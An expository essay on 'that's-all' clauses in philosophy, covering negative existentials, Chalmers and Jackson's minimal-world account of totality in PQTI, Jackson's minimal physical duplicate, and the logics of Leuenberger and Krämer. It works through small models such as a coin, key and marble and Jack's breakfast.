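# The "that's-all" clause: totality facts and negative existentials in world descriptions

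## Why a list of what exists does not settle what does not

A that's-all clause is a statement, added to a description of the world, that the world contains nothing beyond what the description requires. Philosophers add one when they want every truth to follow from some limited set of truths, called the base. Computer scientists assume something similar when they treat a flight missing from an airline's database as nonexistent. The clause adds information even to a description that already covers everything, as a very small world can show.

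An imaginary world contains just three objects: a metal coin, a metal key and a glass marble. Someone lists every positive feature of each object, such as its shape, weight and position, and adds that the three are distinct. If *a*, *b* and *c* name the coin, the key and the marble, and F means "metal" and G means "glass", the core of the list is Fa, Fb, Gc. It is also true that this world contains no angels and that everything in it is F or G.

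Neither of these follows from the list. If the same world also contained an angel, *d*, who is neither metal nor glass, every line on the list would still be true, because the coin, the key and the marble would be unchanged. But there would now be an angel, and something would be neither F nor G. Since the list is true in both worlds, nothing that is true in one and false in the other can follow from it.

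A longer list does not help. The writer could describe every atom of the coin, or add that the coin, the key and the marble are each not an angel, and *d* would still be compatible with the list. The list entails that there are at least three things, but not that there are at most three. The writer needs the premise ∀x(x=a ∨ x=b ∨ x=c), in words "everything is the coin, the key or the marble". Given that premise, "everything is F or G" follows, and so does "there are no angels" if the list includes the three lines about not being an angel. But a fourth object could make the premise false while the list stayed true, so the list does not entail the premise, and the writer has to add it separately.

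"There are no angels" is a negative existential, a statement that there is nothing of some kind. "Everything is F" is a universal truth, a truth about all things. It amounts to the negative existential "there is nothing that is not F".

### The preservation argument

Bertrand Russell already held in 1918 that particular premises never yield a universal conclusion, and most philosophers find this obvious. The abstract of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) describes it as almost a platitude, and Pigden's review of the book calls it "BR's Law" to keep the two Russells apart. *Barriers to Consequence* (Restall and Russell 2010) treats it formally alongside Hume's Law, the more contested thesis that no "ought" follows from an "is". Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* then derives both from a single theorem, together with similar barriers for the future, for necessity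 and for words like "I" and "here".

The argument uses some model theory. A model is a set of objects, called the domain, together with an interpretation that assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. A conclusion follows from premises when it is true in every model that makes the premises true. One model extends another if it contains all the other's objects, assigns each name to the same object, and gives those objects exactly the same properties and relations to one another. It may also contain new objects of any sort.

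If ∃xRx ("something is R") is true in a model, then some object in the domain is R. That object is still in the domain of any extension of the model, and it is still R, so the sentence stays true. The same holds for any sentence of the form "there are such-and-such objects, related thus", as long as the "thus" contains no further "every" or "some". By contrast, adding one object that is not F makes a true ∀xFx false, and adding one object that is R makes a true ¬∃xRx false.

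Suppose a description remains true in every extension of its models, and a statement is false in N, an extension of one of those models. The description is then true in N while the statement is false, so the description does not entail the statement.

The addition must start from a model *of the description*, because a sentence that additions can falsify sometimes follows from one that they can't. For example, "p or everything is R" follows from p. It is still a universal sentence on Russell's definition, because adding a non-R object falsifies it in a world where p is false and everything is R. But that world is not a model of the premise p. Russell therefore qualifies the theorem so that the barrier holds unless every extension of every model of the premises makes the conclusion true.

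The theorem is modest, and the "unless" arguably makes it nearly trivial. Every model counts as an extension of itself, so a statement follows from a description that survives extension exactly when no addition to any world that fits the description would make the statement false. The theorem is still useful for testing whether a description needs a that's-all clause to yield some truth, because one can try adding something to a world that fits the description and check whether the statement becomes false.

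The test is whether adding things to the world could make a true sentence false, whatever words the sentence contains. "It is not the case that something is not R" is universal, although it doesn't contain "every". "Everything that is R is R" contains "every", but no addition could falsify it. (For the same reason, "there are no round squares" doesn't need a that's-all clause, although it is a negative existential.) "Some building is taller than every other building" opens with "some", yet a new and taller pair of twin towers would make it false. The test still matches a sentence's form exactly, up to logical equivalence. By the Łoś–Tarski theorem, a classical result of model theory, the first-order sentences that, if true, stay true under all extensions are exactly those equivalent to an existential sentence, one that opens with a string of "there is" and has no other quantifiers.

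One angel is enough to establish "there are angels", and the sentence stays true whatever else is added to the world. Its negation, "there are no angels", could be made false by adding an angel, so no stock of coins, keys and marbles, however large, can establish it. Russell traces this asymmetry to the fact that extension runs only from smaller to larger. A change of speaker can always be reversed, so a sentence with a word like "I" and its negation are equally fragile.

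### Negative truths that positive ones can settle

A positive description can still settle some negative truths. "The marble is not metal" is a local negative truth, meaning that it is about an object on the list. Adding an angel does not change the marble, so local negative truths survive additions as well as positive ones do. Often the positive truths are enough to settle them, since a thing that is green all over, for example, is not red.

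Strictly, formal logic alone does not license the inference from "the marble is green all over" to "the marble is not red", since a model may place the same object under both "green" and "red". The inference needs the further premise "nothing is both green all over and red", which is itself universal in form. But this premise is a priori, meaning that a person can know it without evidence from experience, and it holds however much the world contains, so the list does not need to include it. No comparable premise leads from "the marble is glass" to "there are no angels", because a glass marble and an angel can both exist.

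Positive information seems to settle some negative existentials, such as "there is no elephant in this crate". If the crate is full of sand to the lid, there is no elephant in it. This follows partly because "full" covers every part of the crate, which makes it a small that's-all clause, and partly because sand and an elephant cannot occupy the same space.

We could try the same with the whole universe. Let P be the complete physical description of what there is at each point of space and time, with what properties and under what laws. P rules out extra elephants at the points it covers. It does not rule out an elephant in a second, unconnected space unless it also states that these are all the points. Why, then, does P not rule out angels?

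David Chalmers and Frank Jackson (2001) point out in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that P is compatible with further, nonphysical entities, such as angels or epiphenomenal ectoplasm, a ghostly stuff that affects nothing. Sand can keep an elephant out of a place because both are made of matter, but no field strength at a point excludes an angel from that point, and an angel may have no location at all. The laws of physics do not rule out these entities either, since those laws govern physical things, and ectoplasm that affects nothing breaks none of them. Adding to P that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause and no other would rule out angels that move physical things, but not angels that have no physical effects.

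P does not imply universal truths either, including some that seem purely biological. Chalmers and Jackson observe that P does not imply that all living beings contain DNA. A biologist with complete physical information could find DNA in every organism made of matter, but a single living being made of something else would still make the generalisation false.

This creates a problem for a natural definition of physicalism, the view that the world is at bottom purely physical. The definition is that the physical facts entail all the facts. But the physical facts do not entail that there are no angels, so if there are none, physicalism is false on this definition, even though a physicalist should welcome their absence. Leuenberger (2014), in *Total Logic*, therefore treats the definition as unfair to physicalism and takes up Jackson and Chalmers's proposal to add a totality clause to the physical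 facts.

### Three things a clause can close

"That's all" can mean several things, and in the world of the coin, the key and the marble they come apart.

"That's all" can mean that the list includes every instance of a predicate it uses, which is called predicate closure. Applied to "metal", it gives ∀x(Fx → x=a ∨ x=b), meaning that nothing is metal except the coin and the key. It follows that neither the marble nor any fourth object is metal. There could still be other objects that are not metal, such as a wooden spoon.

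Or it can mean that the list includes every individual. This is domain closure, the earlier premise that everything is the coin, the key or the marble. Domain closure rules out the spoon, but it does not imply predicate closure. If the list merely omits "the marble is metal", the marble could still be partly metal as well as glass under domain closure.

Suppose the list has words for materials, shapes and positions but none for angels. Closing "metal" and "glass" leaves open whether there are angels, since *d* is neither metal nor glass. Even domain closure does not fully rule them out. Logically, the marble itself might be an angel, because sentences without the word "angel" put no limit on what that word applies to. Most people would reply that a marble plainly could not be an angel, and they may be right, but that reply relies on a bridge like the one about red and green. Vocabulary closure,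 the claim that every kind of thing there is has a word in the list, would exclude angels as such, because the list has no word for them.

Predicate closure and domain closure come from the logic of databases, which owes much to the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. "Vocabulary closure" is a label coined here for something that usually goes unnamed. Predicate closure and domain closure can each be written as one sentence in the list's own terms, but vocabulary closure can't, because it generalises over kinds for which the list has no terms. A physical description implies that there are no angels only if vocabulary closure is added, since angels would not be instances of any kind that physics describes.

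### Scrutability and PQTI

The best-known use of the clause is in a project that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew the forces of nature and the position of every item in it, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Chalmers (2012), in *Constructing the World*, sets out to repair the idea. One repair is needed because of a negative existential. If the world contains no such intellect, that is a truth about the world, but no such intellect could know it, because adding one to the world would make that truth false. Chalmers therefore has the intellect reason from outside the world, using conditionals of the form "if the basic truths hold, then this follows." A truth is scrutable from a base, in the sense most relevant here, when that conditional is a priori. The base must also be compact, meaning it uses a limited range of concepts and no tricks, such as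 coding the whole state of the world into one number.

Chalmers's base is PQTI, where T is the that's-all clause. P contains the physical truths. In 2001 these were the truths of microphysics and its laws. DeRosset (2015) notes in his *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World* that by the time of the book they also included the physical truths about larger objects. Q adds truths about conscious experience, such as what it is like to see red, which many philosophers think no amount of physics would reveal to someone who had never seen a colour. I adds who one is and what time it is. Chalmers and Jackson compare it to a "you are here" marker on a map. In their example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical make-up. A complete objective map does not reveal which planet is one's own, and so does not reveal whether water is H2O.

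To argue that such a base is enough, Chalmers imagines a Cosmoscope, a device that stores all this information and makes it usable. It can zoom in on any region of the universe, reproduce any creature's experience for the user, and work out what would have happened under other conditions. Donaldson (2014), reviewing *Constructing the World*, says that a reasonably intelligent user could use it to find out, for example, who Jack the Ripper was, whether there will be a third world war, and whether there is life on other planets.

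If there is life on Mars, the user can settle whether there is life beyond Earth by finding it. But if there is no life beyond Earth, the user can search every planet and still not be entitled to answer "no", for the same reason that the biologist could not be sure about DNA. DeRosset makes the same point with ghosts. Assuming that ghosts are neither physical nor phenomenal (that is, not a matter of conscious experience), a device that conveys only P, Q and I gives its user no information about whether they exist, and only T settles the question.

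The meaning of T depends on the description it is added to. Chalmers and Jackson explain T in terms of minimal worlds, roughly the smallest worlds that fit the description, and apply it to P and Q together. If the truths about consciousness do not follow from the physical ones, then consciousness is something over and above P, just as an angel would be, and "P, and that's all" is false.

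## How the clause works: the smallest world that fits the description

T has to exclude angels without mentioning them. A base that listed every kind of thing that doesn't exist would never end, and it would need words for kinds nobody has thought of. Chalmers and Jackson avoid this by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Many possible worlds fit P, some with angels and some without, and a world with angels is bigger than an otherwise identical world without them. T is the statement that our world is as small as P allows.

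### Outstripping and minimal worlds

Chalmers and Jackson define the relevant sense of "bigger" with a relation they call outstripping. World W1 outstrips world W2 if some proper part of W1 is a qualitative duplicate of W2, "and the reverse is not the case". A qualitative duplicate is a perfect copy, and a proper part is any part short of the whole. If an angel is added to the world of the coin, the key and the marble, the new world outstrips the old one. A world of ten spoons also has more things in it than the old one, but neither of these worlds outstrips the other, because neither contains a copy of the other.

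The words "and the reverse is not the case" matter for endless worlds, such as a row of identical marbles with a first marble and no last. Everything after the first marble is a perfect copy of the whole row, so without those words this world would outstrip itself.

The definition relies on duplicates, which are things with the same intrinsic properties (roughly, the properties a thing has regardless of its surroundings). But intrinsic properties are often explained as those that never differ between duplicates, which makes the definitions circular. Chalmers and Jackson accept that we have to take some notion in the circle as primitive, perhaps minimality, outstripping or containing a duplicate. They also suggest starting from intrinsic properties, so that W1 outstrips W2 if W1 has counterparts of all the intrinsic properties and relations in W2, but W2 does not have counterparts of all those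 in W1.

I don't need a definition to see that adding an angel makes a world bigger, but extra properties are harder than extra things.

Suppose the coin has a ghostly glow that no physical instrument can detect. T should exclude the glow, just as it excludes angels. But a glowing coin isn't a duplicate of a dull one, so the glowing world contains a copy of the dull world only if the glow is a part of the coin and the remainder is a dull coin. *The Metaphysics of Totality*, a University of Glasgow project description, makes the general point that outstripping gives the right verdicts only if things have some, but not all, of their properties as parts. If lacking a glow were also a part of the dull coin, the glowing world would be missing that part and would no longer contain a copy of the dull world. Starting from intrinsic properties avoids treating a glow as a part, but it needs the same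 restriction, because "not glowing" must not count as one of the properties to match.

A P-world is a possible world in which P is true. A minimal P-world is a P-world that outstrips no other P-world, and T is the statement that our world is a minimal P-world.

To derive "there are no angels", suppose that P and T are true and that there is an angel. Removing only the angel leaves a world where P is still true, because P concerns only physical matters and those haven't changed. The original world outstrips this smaller P-world, so it isn't a minimal P-world. This contradicts T, so there are no angels.

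The DNA case works the same way. P settles what all the organisms made of ordinary matter are like, and suppose that every one of them contains DNA. A living being without DNA would then be something P doesn't require. Removing it would leave a smaller P-world, so a world with such a being isn't minimal. Given P and T, then, all living beings contain DNA.

Both derivations use a premise about subtraction, that every P-world with angels outstrips some P-world without them. Chalmers and Jackson find this plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definitions. If nothing could exist without angels, T would not rule them out.

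### A model with sixteen worlds

To check what T does in a small model, suppose that only four basic positive facts are possible: there is a coin (c), there is a key (k), there is an angel (a) and there is a ghost (g). A world is any set of these facts, which gives sixteen worlds, including the empty one. One world outstrips another if it includes all of the other's facts and at least one more.

| Description | Worlds that fit | Minimal worlds |
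|---|---|---|
| There is a coin and a key | {c,k}, {c,k,a}, {c,k,g}, {c,k,a,g} | {c,k} |
| There is a coin | All eight worlds that include c | {c} |
| There is a coin, and there is an angel or a ghost | {c,a}, {c,g}, {c,a,g}, and the same three with k added | {c,a}, {c,g} |

If the actual world is {c,k}, then "There is a coin and a key" is true, and so is the matching T. Together they entail that there are no angels and no ghosts, although neither appears in the description.

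"There is a coin" is also true in {c,k}, but its T is false, because the actual world contains a key that the description doesn't require. So T is a substantive claim, and anyone who adds it to an incomplete description will infer falsehoods, in this case that there is no key.

Now suppose the actual world is {c,a}. "There is a coin, and there is an angel or a ghost" is true there, and so is its T, since {c,a} is minimal. It follows that there is no key, and that there aren't both an angel and a ghost. It doesn't follow that there is an angel, because {c,g} is also minimal. T excludes anything beyond what the description requires, but if either of two things would satisfy the description, T doesn't determine which one exists.

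### Jackson's minimal physical duplicate

Physicalists still need T to draw conclusions from a description, even if they can state their view by comparing whole worlds. They could say that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that any two worlds alike in physical respects are alike in mental respects. Such a comparison automatically includes some negative information that a description has to state. *Scrutability, Supervenience, and Grounding* (2012), an excursus in Chalmers's book, uses the example of apples. If apples are distributed in the same way in two worlds, both contain equally many. But the positive truths about seven apples leave room for an eighth, so to get the number from a description, one has to include truths about where there are no apples or add a that's-all truth about apples.

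For physicalism, though, the free information isn't enough, since two worlds can match in every physical respect while only one of them has ghosts. In his 1998 book, Frank Jackson therefore gives up his opening thesis that any two physical duplicates are duplicates in every respect. *A note on the definition of physicalism* explains that the mere possibility of ghosts would refute that thesis, yet a physicalist can accept that ghosts are possible, as long as none actually exist.

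Jackson's replacement is that any minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a seminar handout, presents this as his best attempt to formulate what physicalism is committed to. A minimal physical duplicate is exactly like our world physically and contains "nothing more by way of kinds and particulars than it must" to be so. This excludes worlds that match ours physically but add ghosts. If our own world has ghosts, however, a minimal physical duplicate lacks them, so it does not duplicate our world in every respect and physicalism comes out false, as it should.

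"Contains nothing it needn't" is a different condition from Chalmers and Jackson's "outstrips no other world that fits", although the two give the same results for ghosts. *A note on the definition of physicalism* illustrates the difference with inverted spectra. Suppose a world could be physically just like ours while people there had red experiences where we have green ones, and the reverse. Suppose also that no physical duplicate of our world could lack experiences altogether. Then every physical duplicate contains colour experiences, but none has to contain the particular ones it does. By Jackson's wording, there are therefore no minimal physical duplicates, and "Every minimal physical duplicate matches our world" is true simply because there are none. The definition then counts physicalism as true even though physics doesn't settle which colours people experience.

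The paper repairs Jackson's wording by adding that a minimal physical duplicate exists. The outstripping version handles the case without a repair. Our world and the inverted one each contain something the other lacks, so neither outstrips the other and both can be minimal. The inverted world is then a minimal physical duplicate that doesn't match ours, so physicalism is false. The paper still prefers Jackson's wording as more intuitive, which is fair, but the outstripping version seems safer to reason with.

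### What changes when Q joins the base

Once Q is in the base, keeping the T that goes with P alone could make the base contradictory. If consciousness is something over and above the physical, a zombie world is possible, one physically like ours but without experiences, and our world outstrips it. P and the old T then imply that nobody is conscious, while Q implies that somebody is. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the base would imply both that there are angels and that there aren't. Chalmers and Jackson avoid this by redefining T as the statement that our world is a minimal world satisfying both P and Q, which leaves the experiences in place and still excludes angels.

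They add that the original T is false whenever Q is true and P doesn't imply Q. This isn't quite right under their exact definition. If spectra could be inverted but zombies were impossible, P wouldn't imply that people have green experiences when they look at grass, yet our world could be a minimal P-world. Their remark does hold for their informal gloss on T, that the world contains only what P implies, which is stronger than the definition. In the model, likewise, {c,a} is a minimal world for "there is a coin, and there is an angel or a ghost", but it contains an angel that the description doesn't imply.

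### A God who exists necessarily

Subtraction also fails for anything that couldn't have been absent. Some theists hold that God exists in every possible world. If they are right, every P-world contains God, including the minimal ones. Adding "and that's all" to a purely physical description would then not exclude God, and might even yield the conclusion that God exists.

Chalmers and Jackson raise this case themselves, and they trace it to the difference between two kinds of possibility. A world is metaphysically possible if things really could have been that way. An epistemic possibility is roughly a maximally specific hypothesis that nobody can rule out a priori. Some hypotheses are epistemically possible but not metaphysically possible, because some necessary truths aren't a priori. On a common view, for instance, there couldn't be H2O without water, but people needed chemistry to find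 that out.

Now suppose that God's existence is necessary but not a priori. Then no metaphysically possible world has our physics and no God, but a priori reasoning can't exclude that combination, so it is epistemically possible. If T requires minimality among metaphysical possibilities, the smallest world that fits the description still contains God. If T requires minimality among epistemic possibilities instead, the hypothesis with God outstrips the one without, and P and T don't imply that God exists. Chalmers and Jackson need the epistemic version because they want to know what a reasoner could work out from the base. They suggest either developing a formal account of epistemic possibility or, for cases like this one, keeping the informal idea that there is nothing more than the description implies.

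A God who exists necessarily is a more awkward case for Jackson's definition of physicalism, which is about metaphysical possibility, because any physical duplicate of our world *must* contain such a God. In *Physicalism and the A Priori*, Jackson grants a version of this point: a necessary God supervenes on everything, including the physical, but this surely doesn't make theists physicalists. The same goes for dualists who think that matter necessitates special mental properties. Jackson therefore defines physicalism about the mind in that paper as the claim that mental properties are identical with properties we can specify without mental concepts. If these forms of theism and dualism are impossible, they aren't counterexamples to supervenience definitions, but Jackson thinks such definitions would still miss part of what physicalists mean.

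### Positive truths and the 2012 version

By 2012 the official version was epistemic. In *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, Chalmers works with scenarios, which are epistemically possible worlds. We can think of a scenario as a description that a priori reasoning can't rule out and that leaves no question open. A that's-all sentence states that one's actual scenario is a minimal scenario satisfying some description, such as PQI. Chalmers gives the example "all positive truths are scrutable from PQI".

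A sentence is positive if, whenever it holds in a world or scenario, it also holds in every world or scenario that outstrips that one. This is the test from the preservation argument, with worlds in place of models. "There is an angel" is positive. "There are no angels" isn't, but its negation is, and deRosset calls such truths anti-positive. Some truths are neither, such as his example "the tallest person is male". Adding a taller woman could make it false, and then adding a still taller man could make its negation false.

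According to deRosset, the book actually uses the version of T about positive truths. Chalmers needs some restriction of this kind because "PQI is complete" is false on the more obvious readings. PQI doesn't contain every truth or its negation, and it doesn't entail every truth either, since it doesn't entail that there are no ghosts. The claim could be true if it is restricted to positive truths.

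"There are no ghosts" now follows without any subtraction. "There are ghosts" is positive, so if it were true, PQI would imply it. But PQI doesn't imply it, so there are no ghosts. For the conclusion to be a priori, the reasoner must be able to know a priori that PQI *doesn't* imply that there are ghosts. Chalmers's argument therefore needs the principle that whatever isn't a priori can be known a priori not to be a priori. That is demanding for a person, who may have missed a proof, but the argument is about an ideal reasoner.

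Of the two versions of T, the one about positive truths is more demanding. In {c,a}, the description "there is a coin, and there is an angel or a ghost" has a true minimality clause, but it doesn't imply the positive truth that there is an angel. The two versions agree when every world that fits the description either duplicates the actual world or outstrips it, as with "there is a coin and a key" in {c,k}.

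### From every positive truth to every truth

*The Whole Truth*, a University of Glasgow research project that ran from 2016 to 2017, distinguishes descriptions that entail every truth from descriptions that entail every positive truth. Here, a true description is strongly complete if it entails every truth and weakly complete if it entails every positive truth. Weak completeness does not cover truths stated with "no", "only" or "exactly". The central result about T is that adding it to any weakly complete description D produces a strongly complete one.

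Let W be the actual world and D a weakly complete description of it. Let V be any world where D and T are both true, that is, any minimal D-world. If every such V is a duplicate of W, then whatever is true in W is true in every world where D and T are both true, as strong completeness requires.

The statement "the world is, or contains, a duplicate of W" is true in W. It is also positive, because any world that outstrips one containing a duplicate of W contains a duplicate of W too. Since D entails every positive truth, D entails this one, so it is true in V. Either V is a duplicate of W, in which case the proof is finished, or V contains a duplicate of W as a proper part.

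Take the case of the proper part. V can't outstrip W, because V is a minimal D-world and W is a D-world. By the definition of outstripping, the only thing that could stop V from outstripping W is that W also contains a duplicate of V as a proper part. So each world contains a duplicate of the other. The proof now needs an assumption, that worlds containing duplicates of each other are themselves duplicates. Finite worlds satisfy it, though some infinite ones may not. Given the assumption, V is a duplicate of W after all. ∎

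Adding T carries no extra risk of falsehood here, because T is true whenever D is weakly complete, meaning that D captures all the positive truths. In that case every D-world is or contains a copy of W, so W can't outstrip any of them.

"Every truth" needs two qualifications. First, duplicates agree on qualitative truths, those that don't depend on which particular individuals exist. Some philosophers think a world could be just like ours but contain a twin of Obama instead of him. If they are right, the proof doesn't show that Obama himself exists. Second, the proof treats truths as conditions on worlds, whether or not anyone has a sentence for them. It may be impossible to spell out "The world contains a duplicate of W" in any ordinary language.

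The second qualification matters for an objection that deRosset makes to the 2012 version. Suppose it is a priori that temperature is whatever best plays a certain role, such as causing sensations of heat. In our world, that is the average kinetic energy of molecules. Adding enough of an imaginary nonphysical "caloric fluid" that plays the role better would make "temperature is molecular kinetic energy" false. But further additions could also make its negation false, so the truth about temperature is neither positive nor anti-positive. If being caloric fluid means playing the role best, "there is caloric fluid" is neither positive nor anti-positive either, so the argument that ruled out ghosts doesn't apply.

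The proof suggests a reply. A world with caloric fluid contains some particular substance that ours lacks, and "there is a substance just like *that*" is positive even if "there is caloric fluid" isn't. One could therefore list every conceivable candidate, C1, C2 and so on, and let T exclude them all. DeRosset considers this reply and finds a gap. We might be able to know a priori, of each substance, that it is on the list if it is a candidate, yet not be able to know a priori that every candidate is on the list. In the example of the coin, the key and the marble, one can know a priori of each object that it is one of the three, but nobody can know a priori that everything is. The list of candidates would likewise need its own that's-all clause to rule out any candidates not on it.

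## The logic of "and that's all"

In Chalmers's base, T is a single statement about one description, PQI. But people add "and that's all" to many kinds of statements, which suggests treating it as an operator, an expression that turns one statement into another, as "not" does. Let T(p) stand for "p, and that's all". If physicalists claim that the physical truths *and that's all* entail every truth, nobody can assess their claim without knowing what T(p) entails.

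In ordinary logic, whatever follows from p also follows from p and q together, a property called monotonicity. Reasoning from "this is my description, and that's all" is non-monotonic, because adding to the description can remove conclusions. In the model with sixteen worlds, where only a coin, a key, an angel and a ghost can exist, T("there is a coin") implies that there is no key, but T("there is a coin and a key") implies that there is one. Circumscription and only-knowing, two formal systems from computer science, are also non-monotonic.

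The logic that governs T can still be monotonic. If we keep the premise T("there is a coin") and add "there is a key" as a separate premise, it still follows that there is no key, which contradicts the new premise. We lose that conclusion only when the new information goes inside the operator.

### Leuenberger's system

In *Total Logic*, Leuenberger adds the "that's all" operator T to propositional logic, in which letters stand for whole statements and are combined using "not", "and" and "or". A model is a set of worlds with a relation of outstripping between them. T(p) is true at exactly the minimal p-worlds. In *Grounds and Truthmakers*, Krämer (2023) summarises this logic and compares it with two of his own.

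Several principles follow from the definition. T(p) implies p. It also implies T(T(p)), so repeating "and that's all" adds nothing. A third principle, which Leuenberger calls the rule of inverse monotonicity, is that if p entails q, then p and T(q) together imply T(p). In other words, if "q, and that's all" is true, we can replace q with any stronger description that is also true. Suppose there is a coin, and that's all. Then "there is a coin and no key" is true, and it entails "there is a coin". By the rule, there is a coin and no key, and that's all.

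The rule doesn't hold in the other direction. In the world {c,k}, "there is a coin and a key" entails "there is a coin", but T is true of the longer statement and false of the shorter one.

Leuenberger's base system is sound and complete for all models of this kind, so it proves exactly the sentences that are true at every world in every such model. These include models where "outstripping" is an arbitrary relation that has nothing to do with size. Real outstripping is transitive, meaning that if one world outstrips another, it also outstrips whatever that one outstrips. The base system can't prove everything that follows from transitivity, but Leuenberger shows that it can with one more axiom scheme. Krämer finds it hard to say what the scheme means intuitively. The enlarged system is also complete for models in which no two worlds outstrip each other, so adding this condition, which real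 outstripping also satisfies, yields no new theorems.

"Either there is a coin or there isn't, and that's all" adds "that's all" to a tautology. It is true only at a minimal world, meaning one that outstrips no other, such as the empty world in the model. An axiom denying all such statements would amount to saying that no world is minimal. Leuenberger considers this axiom but doesn't endorse it, and Krämer likewise sees no clear reason to exclude an empty world.

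The operator behaves most strangely with "or". In the world {c,k}, the statement "there is a coin and a key, or there is an angel, and that's all" is true, where "that's all" applies to everything before it. Its minimal worlds are {c,k} and {a}, and neither outstrips the other. But "there is a coin and a key, or there is a coin, and that's all" is false in {c,k}, because a coin alone would have been enough. Adding an alternative leaves the statement true if the alternative requires something the actual world lacks, but makes it false if less than the actual world would satisfy the alternative. Krämer doubts that any intuitive reading of "that's all" follows this pattern. He doesn't count this as an objection by itself, since Leuenberger wasn't trying to describe ordinary speech.

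### Answers to questions about what couldn't be otherwise

Krämer's main complaint is about necessary truths. On the possible-worlds view, the content of a statement is the set of worlds where it is true, and p entails q if q is true in every world where p is true. The truths of pure set theory are plausibly all necessary, so they are true in every world and every statement entails them. So if a complete account of a subject is a truth that entails every truth about it, "snow is white" is a complete account of set theory.

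Another example is the question of which whole numbers solve x² − 4 = 0. The answer "2 and −2, and that's all" is complete, while "2 is a solution" is correct but incomplete. But both are necessary truths, so they have the same content on the possible-worlds view, which has to count both as complete.

Putting T in front of the answers makes things worse. "2 and −2 are solutions" is true in every world, including those smaller than ours, so ours is not a minimal world in which it is true. If T means minimality, then T("2 and −2 are solutions") is false.

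Considering only a particular subject matter, such as numbers, instead of the whole world does not solve the problem. David Lewis restricts attention to a subject matter by grouping together the worlds that are exactly alike in that respect. But all worlds are alike in respect of pure sets, so they form a single group and every truth still counts as complete. Krämer also considers requiring a complete truth to entail the others by logic alone. This fails when the subject matter belongs to logic itself. A complete account of identity should include the fact that if x = y and y = z, then x = z, but this is a logical truth, so "snow is white" entails it too.

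Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pair "snow is white" and "the proposition that snow is white is true", only the second of which is about a proposition. Not everyone thinks that such distinctions reflect differences in the world. According to *Hyperintensionality* in The Philosophers' Magazine, intensionalists hold that facts which necessarily obtain together are the same fact. An intensionalist could therefore say that "2 is a solution" doesn't leave out any fact about the world, even though it is unhelpful to tell a student this.

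### States in place of worlds

Krämer uses Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, which replaces worlds with states. A state can be small, such as its being cold or its being rainy, and any states can be fused into a bigger one. States needn't obtain, and some are impossible. A statement's content consists of the states that would make it true and those that would make it false.

A state makes a statement true only if all of the state is relevant to it. Its being cold makes "it is cold" true, but its being cold and rainy does not, because the rain is irrelevant. *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* (2026) notes the odd result that "it is cold" no longer follows from "it is cold and rainy" if the same state must make both premise and conclusion true. Krämer therefore uses a looser relation, in which one statement entails another if every truthmaker of the first *contains* a truthmaker of the second.

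That is enough to determine the equation. The state of 2 being a solution doesn't contain the state of −2 being one, so "2 is a solution" doesn't entail "−2 is a solution" and isn't complete. Similarly, no truthmaker of "snow is white" contains any facts about sets.

Some consequences still follow automatically. The state of Kant's being a bachelor presumably contains the state of his being unmarried, so "Kant was a bachelor" entails "Kant was unmarried", and some cases of this kind may be far from obvious. Krämer replies by distinguishing two notions of completeness. A description is complete in the worldly sense if it covers every fact in full detail, and restating a fact in other words can't add to that. Someone might also want to know which representations are accurate, but he thinks that needs a separate theory. I expect an intensionalist would say the same about −2, so the distinction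 doesn't settle the dispute. It helps Krämer only if the two solutions are different facts.

### How δ and Δ work

To add "and that's all", Krämer starts with single states. For any state s, he takes there to be a state δ(s), the state of s obtaining and that being all. He doesn't define δ in other terms but lays down four constraints:

- δ(s) contains s.
- δ(s) is incompatible with every state it doesn't contain.
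- δ(s) contains nothing positive that s doesn't contain.
- δ(s) and δ(t) are the same state exactly when s and t have the same positive part.

Let s be the state of there being a coin and a key. By the third constraint, δ(s) doesn't contain an angel, so by the second it is incompatible with one. If δ(s) is possible, it settles every question, so it is a whole world, namely {c,k}. The constraints also imply that δ(δ(s)) is δ(s), because δ(s) has the same positive part as s. *That's It!*, the later of Krämer's two papers on the subject, limits the fourth constraint to possible states and replaces it with weaker principles for the rest.

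The operator on statements, Δ, is then defined so that the truthmakers of Δ(p) are the states δ(s) for each truthmaker s of p. As with T, Δ(p) entails p, and Δ(Δ(p)) is the same as Δ(p). Unlike with T, Δ(p or q) is the same as "Δ(p) or Δ(q)". In Krämer's supporting example, someone who says "I had two or three glasses of orange juice, and that's it" seems to mean that he had two and that's it, or three and that's it.

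It is harder to say what makes Δ(p) false. Krämer first considers the rule that any state incompatible with every truthmaker of Δ(p) makes it false. A problem case is "the ball is red all over, green all over and round, and that's all". Its truthmaker is impossible and therefore incompatible with everything, so even the ball's being round would help to make the statement false. Under the narrower rule in *That's It!*, when p has just one truthmaker s, whatever makes p false also makes Δ(p) false, and so does any completed state other than δ(s).

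### Jack's breakfast

Suppose Jack had only eggs and bacon for breakfast. He could say "I had eggs and bacon, and that's all", which implies that he had no coffee. Or he could say "I had eggs, I had bacon, and I either had coffee or I didn't, and that's all." This is also true, but intuitively it doesn't imply that he had no coffee, since he seems to have deliberately left that open.

"I either had coffee or I didn't" is a tautology, so without "that's all" the two answers are true in exactly the same worlds. Any account based only on worlds must therefore give the two answers the same consequences when "that's all" is included. On the minimal-worlds account, both rule out coffee.

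To see where the accounts differ, suppose the only other things Jack could have had are coffee and juice. Four worlds fit his longer answer before he adds "that's all": he has eggs and bacon alone, with coffee, with juice, or with both. Chalmers and Jackson take all four together and look for the minimal ones, which leaves only the world where he has eggs and bacon alone.

Krämer finds the minimal worlds for each truthmaker before combining the results. Jack's answer has one truthmaker with coffee and another without. The worlds with coffee are {e,b,c} and {e,b,c,j}, and the smaller is {e,b,c}. The worlds without coffee are {e,b} and {e,b,j}, and the smaller is {e,b}. Combining the results gives {e,b,c} and {e,b}, so the answer now leaves coffee open but still rules out juice, which seems right. The order matters because {e,b,c} outstrips {e,b}, so comparing the two would eliminate {e,b,c}.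 For "there is a coin, and there is an angel or a ghost", the order makes no difference, because neither {c,a} nor {c,g} outstrips the other.

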